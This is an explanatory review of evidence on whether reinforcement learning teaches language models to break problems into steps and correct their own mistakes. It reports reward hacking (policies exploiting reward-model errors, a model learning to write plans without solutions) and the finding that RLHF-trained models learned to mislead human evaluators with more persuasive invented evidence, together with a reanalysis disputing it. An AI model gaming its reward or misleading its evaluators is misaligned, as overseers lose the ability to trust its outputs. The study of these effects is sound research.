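# Reinforcement learning, stepwise decomposition and self-correction in language models

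## The claim and the kinds of training it covers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training it this way means sampling answers from the model, scoring them, and adjusting the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers first used the method to make models write what people prefer to read. Since 2024 they have also used it, on a much larger scale, to make models better at mathematics and programming. A common explanation of why that works is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to break hard problems into smaller steps and to find and fix its own mistakes.

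The best-known statement of this claim dates from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before it answers. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that, through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones", and learns to switch approach when the current one fails.

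OpenAI supported the announcement with test scores. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier model. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1,673 and GPT-4o 808. Two charts showed that o1's AIME accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and as the model used more to think before answering. These results are good evidence that the training raised accuracy. But they all measure final answers, and a model could make the same gains by correcting more of its mistakes, planning better, or making fewer mistakes in the first place.

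OpenAI did not say what it rewarded or which problems it trained on. It also did not publish a comparison run, in which the same starting model goes through the same process with one ingredient removed. GPT-4o cannot serve as that comparison, because OpenAI did not say how else the two models differ. The announcement does include several chains of thought, and in one of them o1-preview, the early release, tries and rejects several readings of a cipher. But OpenAI chose these examples, so they do not show how often such changes of course prevent a wrong answer. Outsiders have had little other evidence. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, says that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works and relies on the wording of the announcement to reconstruct it.

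OpenAI does not credit human feedback with any of this in the announcement. It mentions human judges only as testers, who preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding but not on some natural-language tasks. In explaining why it hides the chain of thought from users, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", since it may want to monitor that text unaltered. OpenAI (2024) does refer in passing to an "RLHF alignment step" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in the system card for o1, a safety report from that December. So human feedback probably had some part in making the product, but OpenAI has not named it as the source of the reasoning.

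OpenAI repeated the claim in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which credits reinforcement learning with helping o1 to correct errors and break down tasks, and then compares whole models. One comparison comes close to testing decomposition. For the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI's staff split each problem into its official subtasks and had a contest version of o1 attempt them separately. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. The later model o3 received each problem whole and scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. This is suggestive, but o3 also had far more training and some fresher data, and the paper reports no run of o3 on the split problems. By September 2026, OpenAI was still using almost the same sentence as in the o1 card, writing in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn to "refine their thinking process,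 try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This version of the sentence omits correcting mistakes and breaking down tasks, and neither card specifies the reward.

The claim may well be true, but the announcement is a company's summary of its own product. Testing the claim requires experiments whose starting model, reward and measurements are public.

### From a base model to a policy

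Such experiments begin with a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text and does not yet reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with more questions about capitals. The training text includes a great deal of worked mathematics, and many developers add more in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. A base model may therefore have been trained on many examples of people splitting up problems and correcting errors before reinforcement learning begins.

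Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers show the model example answers and train it to reproduce them, with the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert; more recent recipes use around a million. This stage can teach stepwise decomposition and self-correction by imitation if the examples contain them. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was fine-tuned on samples of long reasoning before its main run of reinforcement learning. The examples cannot easily supply the model's own current mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually can, because it is on-policy, meaning that the current model generates the training text.

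"Policy" is the field's word for the model as a probability distribution. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible text $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The general objective is to find the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

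The first term is the average reward $r$ over texts that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own texts. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on texts that the reference model would seldom generate. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

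The penalty came into language-model training early, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives several reasons for it: it keeps the model's output varied, keeps the policy within the range of texts where the learned reward can be trusted, and in some tasks keeps the writing coherent and on topic. Many later reasoning runs drop the penalty. According to Lambert, they do so because their rewards are harder to exploit and longer runs benefit from room to explore. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the objective with a reward of +1 or −1 and no penalty.

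A rare solution can be hard to learn even when the penalty for learning it is small, because training seldom samples it. In *Tülu 3*, the report on an open family of models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave a reward of 10 for a right answer and set $\beta$ at 0.05 for their smallest model. Suppose that the reference model writes a certain kind of solution once in a million tries, and that training makes the policy write it every time. The KL divergence is then $\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8, and the penalty is about 0.7, which is small compared with the reward of 10. But a standard run in that project sampled only about 100,000 answers in total, so it would most likely never have produced the solution and rewarded it. Reinforcement learning can still build a habit in stages from more common pieces, but it has to start from something the model already writes occasionally.

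A model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong. Suppose it gives four answers and one is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Common algorithms subtract this average from each reward, so the right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the model shifts toward the right one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, each counts zero and the model does not change. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

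The usual reward gives every token in an answer the same credit, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* explains. Training reinforces a sentence that caught an error exactly as much as the padding around it. A difference emerges only over many samples, because text that tends to appear in right answers is reinforced more often than it is penalized. A reward for right answers could therefore encourage decomposition or self-correction without rewarding either directly. It could equally encourage phrases that tend to appear in right answers but don't help produce them.

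### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a learned estimate of human judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$. Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that score highly. The procedure checks whether answers are right only to the extent that the people comparing them did.

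Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Lambert and colleagues, who coined the name in *Tülu 3*, kept the RLHF objective, including its penalty, but used a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, and half were instructions with checkable constraints. For the mathematics problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. It does not check the reasoning. In one experiment, they added a reward model's scores to the program's reward, and the results got worse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) highlights one motive for replacing the reward model, which is that a policy can learn to exploit its errors. There is less to exploit in a program that compares two numbers.

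The two kinds of reward also fail differently. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes the difficulty of RLHF to noisy and inconsistent human judgements, and that of RLVR to how rarely a model succeeds, since it may sample many answers to a hard problem before one passes. RLVR also works only where a program can check the result. The survey therefore treats the methods as complementary, and developers mostly do the same.

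People can easily credit RLHF with a model's reasoning ability because developers combine it with other kinds of training. *Tülu 3* used supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then RLVR. DeepSeek finished R1 with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards and preference reward models. A finished model of this sort has had human feedback and checkable rewards, and often a good deal of imitation as well. People also use "RLHF" loosely for the whole family of methods, as Lambert notes. If anything, a result from the Korean company Naver suggests that RLHF can weaken reasoning. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how Naver's developers tried RLHF after RLVR and saw a slight loss of the reasoning ability that RLVR had built up. They then switched to batches that contain both kinds of example.

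Training methods also differ in how much of the answer they grade. An outcome reward depends on the final answer alone, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Either can come from people, a learned model or, where steps are checkable, a program. The choice matters a good deal for self-correction. If a model makes an error in step three, corrects it in step five and reaches the right answer, an outcome reward scores the solution as highly as a flawless one. A process reward marks step three down, which favours avoiding the error in the first place. An outcome reward also gives full marks to a solution in which two errors cancel out.

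### What would count as evidence

Decomposition here means solving a problem by solving smaller parts of it and combining the results. Numbered steps are weak evidence of this, because a model can lay out any answer that way. A better test uses problems whose parts researchers can also test separately. If a model gets each part of a two-part problem right 80% of the time, the failures are independent and the combining is faultless, it should solve 64% of the whole problems. If training then raises accuracy on each part to 90%, the expected figure rises 17 points to 81%, although the model has learned nothing about dividing or combining. Evidence for decomposition therefore has to be either better results on whole problems than accuracy on the parts predicts, or useful divisions that the model did not make before.

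Self-correction means turning one's own wrong answer or step into a right one. It is intrinsic when no outside signal indicates that anything was wrong. This excludes some impressive cases. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 often writes a simple but slow program and compares its output with that of its fast one. The strategy is the model's own, but it relies on running the code to reveal a mismatch.

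The accounting is simple when a model answers twice, or when researchers can pick out the first answer that it reaches in its chain of thought:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{first-attempt accuracy} + \text{share fixed} - \text{share spoiled}.$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first. On review, it fixes 6 of its 40 wrong answers (15%) and spoils 2 of its 60 right ones (about 3%), so it ends with 64. The same rates would lower a stronger model's score. If it got 90 right at first, it would fix 1.5 on average, spoil 3, and end with 88.5. If training raises the first model's final score from 64 to 74 while it still fixes 6 and spoils 2, the entire gain comes from better first attempts. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a final accuracy of 74% on the AIME, but not the first-attempt accuracy or how often review fixed or spoiled answers.

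Four questions therefore apply to every experiment that follows. Their answers determine whether training taught a behaviour, amplified a rare one, or left an existing one unchanged.

1. Did the starting model already do it? Since reinforcement learning works on what the model samples, this is the likeliest alternative to "taught". Counting the behaviour before training is one check. Another is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, which shows what was within the starting model's reach.

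2. Does it change answers? Reflection, meaning text in which a model re-examines what it has written, can end by confirming the answer that was there before. Only the fixed and spoiled counts show whether it did any good.

3. Did the researchers control for extra text and extra sampling? Either can raise scores alone. On the AIME, o1 went from 74% with one answer per problem to 83% by majority vote over 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000, all without any further training of o1 itself.

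4. Did the reward pay for the behaviour itself? In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a run that started from a base model, correctness depended on the final answer alone, so any self-correction was a by-product. SCoRe, a method that trains a second attempt at the same problem, pays extra for improving on the first. If a behaviour appears under the second kind of reward, that shows a model can learn it when training aims at it, which is a narrower finding than that it arises unasked.

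## Training on human preferences

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, is the first place to look for evidence of whether human feedback taught language models to break problems down and correct themselves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the model's training in enough detail to work out what it could and could not have learned from human judgements.

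### What the raters compared

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors. They wrote model answers for the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first dataset, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on all of them with the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a single pair is

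$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor ranked higher and $y_l$ the one ranked lower. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$ to the contractor's choice, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the scores toward the right order almost three times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores and doesn't include the reason one answer was better.

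In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model gave each finished answer one score, and OpenAI used these scores to update the fine-tuned model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the model. PPO also trains a value function, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. These predictions let PPO give some tokens more credit than others, though they are still predictions of the score for the whole answer.

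Take again a solution with a slip in step three, a correction in step five and the right result. Against a solution with the same slip and no correction, a careful rater would prefer it. Against a clean solution with the same result, it would probably lose. So the pairs reward a visible correction in some comparisons and penalize it in others, and no label marks the correction itself. A reward model could still pick up a pattern over many pairs, if raters noticed which answers were right. (In later projects, people graded single steps.)

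Contractors classified 45.6% of the prompts behind the comparisons as requests for generated text such as stories, 11.2% as brainstorming, and about 15% as questions to answer. Their classification has no category for mathematics or multi-step problems. Two contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons, and reward models correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons were not in their training data.

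The method worked very well for producing answers that people like. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests that they were responding largely to how well a model followed instructions. But the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO stage.

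### GPT-4 before and after

In a more direct test, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the GPT-4 base model with the same model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining.

The averages hide large changes on individual exams. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, from 20% to 32%. AP Calculus fell from 66.7% to 57.8% and SAT Math from 91.4% to 86.2%. Many of these exams are short, however, so a change on any single one isn't good evidence of a pattern. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so a gain of 12 percentage points is three more right answers.

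Both models followed worked examples in the prompt and wrote an explanation before each answer. Given such examples, the base model could therefore already reason in text toward an answer about as successfully as the RLHF model. Free-response questions might have shown more, but OpenAI considered that comparison unfair to the base model, which is worse at following instructions. To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI added problems from two mathematics datasets to its pretraining text.

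Human feedback improved some kinds of accuracy in GPT-4, but its calibration got worse after post-training. OpenAI reports a large gain after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On a sample of multiple-choice questions, the base model's probability for an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, but the match was much looser after post-training. Well-calibrated probabilities could help a model decide which of its answers to recheck. OpenAI also lists failure to double-check work when a mistake is likely among GPT-4's limitations.

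### Asking for a second look

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested self-correction on four chat models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. It was not told whether its first answer was right, so any correction was intrinsic. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

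| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-chat (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
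| Llama-2-chat (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Review lowered accuracy in every row. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' inability to judge whether their reasoning is correct. Some of the differences amount to only a few questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 per test. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5% to 90.0%, for example, is a difference of three questions.

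The wording of the request also affected the results. Llama-2-chat's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 43.5% when it was prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was prompted to verify the answer and explain. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because asking for problems implies that there are some. But none of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy.

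Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues traced several of these to the experimental design. In some studies, the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and it got extra attempts only on questions it had answered wrong. In another study, several copies of a model debated their answers, which worked better than taking a single answer. But with nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%. In a third study, which used a writing task, the review prompt contained requirements that the original prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the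 score to 75.1%.

These results show that preference training, as developers practised it in 2023, was not enough to make review reliable. They leave open whether it made review worse, because Huang and colleagues did not test the same models before RLHF. A small experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) comes closer to that comparison. Models were asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, using written feedback on a first attempt. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, with a standard error of 1.3 points on each. The difference is too small to call a loss, and there is no sign of a gain. The comparison is also loose, because OpenAI had trained some early InstructGPT models on demonstrations alone.

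*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2024 result that ordinary models can often fix a mistake once given its location, but have difficulty locating the first wrong step.

### Less biased answers on request

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models trained with RLHF give less biased answers when asked to. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Ganguli and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, testing each model at points between 50 and 1,000 steps of the same training run. This is a much better way to find out what RLHF contributes.

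One test used questions with too little information to answer. For example, one asks whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using the phone, given only that they were trying to book a cab. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the bias score measures how far a model's other answers follow stereotypes. For the largest model, a request to avoid stereotypes cut the score by about 43%, and adding a prompt to think about how to do so brought the reduction to about 84%. More RLHF lowered the score in every condition, most when the prompt contained only the request.

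The other two tests were less favourable to RLHF. In one, models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations, and the number of RLHF steps had no clear effect. In the other, models advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class. After 50 steps, the largest model was 15 points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, even when told to ignore race. It reached parity at about 600 steps, but by 1,000 steps it was 10 points *more* likely to recommend the Black student.

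Ganguli and colleagues call this "moral self-correction", but the experiments contain no first answer for a model to correct. The prompt included the request to avoid bias and any encouragement to think, and the model answered once. In the accounting above, there is therefore no first-attempt accuracy and no answer to count as fixed or spoiled. The tests measure whether a model can act on an instruction using what it has already learned about stereotypes, and Ganguli and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. InstructGPT's raters had rewarded following instructions, so the benefit from more RLHF is unsurprising. Finding an error that nobody has pointed out is a different task. Even moral self-correction is disputed. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues from behavioural tests and models' internal states that models do not use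 outside feedback effectively when revising such answers.

### Approval and accuracy

If raters cannot tell which answers are right, training on their preferences could make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

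| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions after training. These are the small named pieces into which programmers usually divide a task, so in that sample, at least, training was associated with less visible decomposition.

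For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to approximate how their evaluators checked code. This reward was therefore not strictly human feedback, but closer to a verifiable reward with a very weak check.

The story results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two choices and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward accuracy only through how an argument sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information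 was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check everything either.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general preference model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% (chance level) to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but shortened the stories again, the model did little better than chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, so the finding that RLHF can mislead people may still hold elsewhere. Their result is some of the clearest evidence that a preference reward can raise accuracy when the reward model has what it needs to recognize a right answer. Because it measures only final answers, it doesn't show whether the model read better, reasoned better or caught more of its mistakes.

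### Preference training since 2025

Most recent tests use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so training directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In mathematics, the preference labels often come from whether answers are correct rather than from human judgment, a practice that is standard in this work according to *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). Gains from such training are therefore weak evidence that human feedback helps, even though DPO was developed from RLHF.

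The gains are also uneven. In *BPO* (2025), a model averaged 44.4% on five sets of competition mathematics after supervised fine-tuning, 41.0% with plain DPO, and 46.7% with a modified version of DPO. In *ScRPO* (2025), DPO lowered a small reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME by 4.5 points. Preference tuning looks better as preparation for other training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, compares RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a DPO stage beforehand. The model averaged 74.1 across a range of benchmarks with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it. Naver saw a slight loss with the opposite order, RLHF after RLVR.

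When DPO helps, it may mostly make existing abilities more reliable rather than teach new ones. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to solve logic problems in a form that a program can check. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO. It solved another 25 only after DPO and 8 only before. The more consistent improvement was in how often the models solved problems they could already solve.

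Researchers can also build the comparison around self-correction. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the model is given a problem, some correct steps and then a wrong one. Training raises the probability of a next step that repairs the error, relative to one that continues from it. These comparisons label the correction, which InstructGPT's rankings did not do. The method uses the mathematics of preference training, but its designers choose the behaviour in advance.

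The strongest recent case for preference rewards comes from outside mathematics. Bhaskar (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, required models to write a long chain of thought before replying to everyday requests, and rewarded the result using a preference reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Scores rose by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and by 1 to 3 points on other tasks such as creative writing. The method also worked directly on base models. Preference rewards can evidently train a model to use reasoning text well, including to plan a reply, on tasks where no program can check the answer. Chat scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from planning and how much, if any, came from correcting mistakes.

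## Human grades on each step of a solution

People can also grade each step of a solution instead of comparing whole answers. DeepMind tried this on grade-school mathematics in 2022, and OpenAI on competition mathematics in 2023. This is the kind of human feedback most relevant to the claim, because it evaluates individual steps.

### How a process reward model works

A process reward model is trained to predict such grades. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built one. To get solutions in separate steps, the researchers prompted the GPT-4 base model with a few worked examples, kept the sampled solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them to put each step on its own line. This stage was meant to teach only the format. People then marked each line as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable)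 or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea). Finally, the researchers trained a second model to predict each line's mark on reaching the end of that line.

To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the predictions. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct, a solution with $n$ steps scores

$$p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n,$$

which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Suppose the four steps of a solution get 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. The score is 0.36. A solution with 0.82 on all four steps scores 0.45 and ranks higher, although its average is slightly lower. One weak step is enough to sink a solution.

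In principle, training on this score could encourage decomposition. If the solver replaced the weak third step with two smaller ones rated 0.90 each, the score would double to 0.73. Splitting an already clear step rated 0.95 into two steps with that same rating would lower the score from 0.36 to 0.34. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI measured whether a solver learns to divide its steps this way.

The marks are less promising for self-correction. OpenAI's data has no marks after the first wrong step. DeepMind's annotators looked for the first major mistake, and its researchers labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. A step that corrects an earlier mistake therefore gets no mark in OpenAI's data and is marked incorrect in DeepMind's. The marks do record where a solution first went wrong, which chat models have difficulty finding on their own. But that information trains the reward model,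 and the solver benefits only if it is then trained on the reward model's scores.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

For the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. One such solution reached the right number of face masks using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

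At one extreme, they rewarded the model only for correct answers. They prompted the base model with five worked examples, sampled solutions, fine-tuned the model on the ones with the right answer, and repeated this. This simple form of reinforcement learning is called expert iteration. At the other extreme, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

They also trained two reward models. The outcome model's label for every step was whether the solution's final answer was right. The process model's label was a human judgement of the steps so far, taken from 1,560 solutions that people had marked. They used each model both to pick the best of 96 sampled solutions and as a reward. When the process model was the reward, the solver sampled 96 candidates for each next step, continued from the highest-scoring one, and was then trained on the finished solutions.

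| Training of the solver | How the answer was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Examples in the prompt only | Majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
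| Imitation | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome-model reward | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process-model reward | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training with rewards for correct final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training by imitation, but about a fifth of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. Using the process model to select solutions cut the imitation-trained solver's trace error from 11.4% to 3.5%. This is good evidence that feedback on steps makes the steps sounder.

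The outcome model did nearly as well, even though it was trained without human labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can learn to recognize a sound step more easily than it can learn to work out the answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

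Reinforcement learning on the human marks added little. Compared with using the process model only to pick solutions, it lowered final-answer error from 14.1% to 12.9% and left trace error about the same. (The trace figures are rough. The 3.8% becomes 0.5% if both annotators have to object to a step, and 7.1% if one is enough.) The benefit was larger when the solver gave only a single answer, with error falling from 41.1% to 34.4%. But rewarding right answers instead lowered it to 35.0%, and rewarding the outcome model's score lowered it to 31.2%.

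Each of these solvers had either imitated thousands of stepwise human solutions or started with five in its prompt, so none had to discover that word problems can be solved in small steps.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a much larger scale and with harder problems, taken from a dataset of competition mathematics called MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed people solutions that reached a wrong answer but were scored highly by the current process model, since each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that choosing solutions at random would take about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

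In the main test, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. The process model's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome model's for 72.4%, and the majority vote's for 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

The comparison between the two reward models isn't clean because their training data differed. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. So Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with small models that all trained on the same solutions, which the large process model graded in place of humans. The models trained on step grades again did better, at every amount of data tested.

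The 78.2% figure is the share of problems for which the process model picked a right solution from the solver's own samples. The solver did not learn from the human marks. It was the same for all three methods, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that marks on steps produce a better judge of solutions, but it can't show that they teach a solver to decompose problems, because the solver learned its line-by-line format from supervised examples before anyone marked a line.

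### Step scores as a reward since 2025

Both studies came before o1 and the reasoning models that followed it. DeepSeek later tried training with process reward models while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists this among the project's failed attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power. The paper adds that process reward models are still good at ranking finished answers, and that the failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable.

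The third objection has held up well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest thing to a direct test of human step grades as a reward. They trained a process model on PRM800K and used it to train three of Alibaba's Qwen models. With the usual method, which credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on, training collapsed after 25 updates. Steps that set out an approach tended to score higher than steps that carried it out, so the model learned to write plans without solutions.

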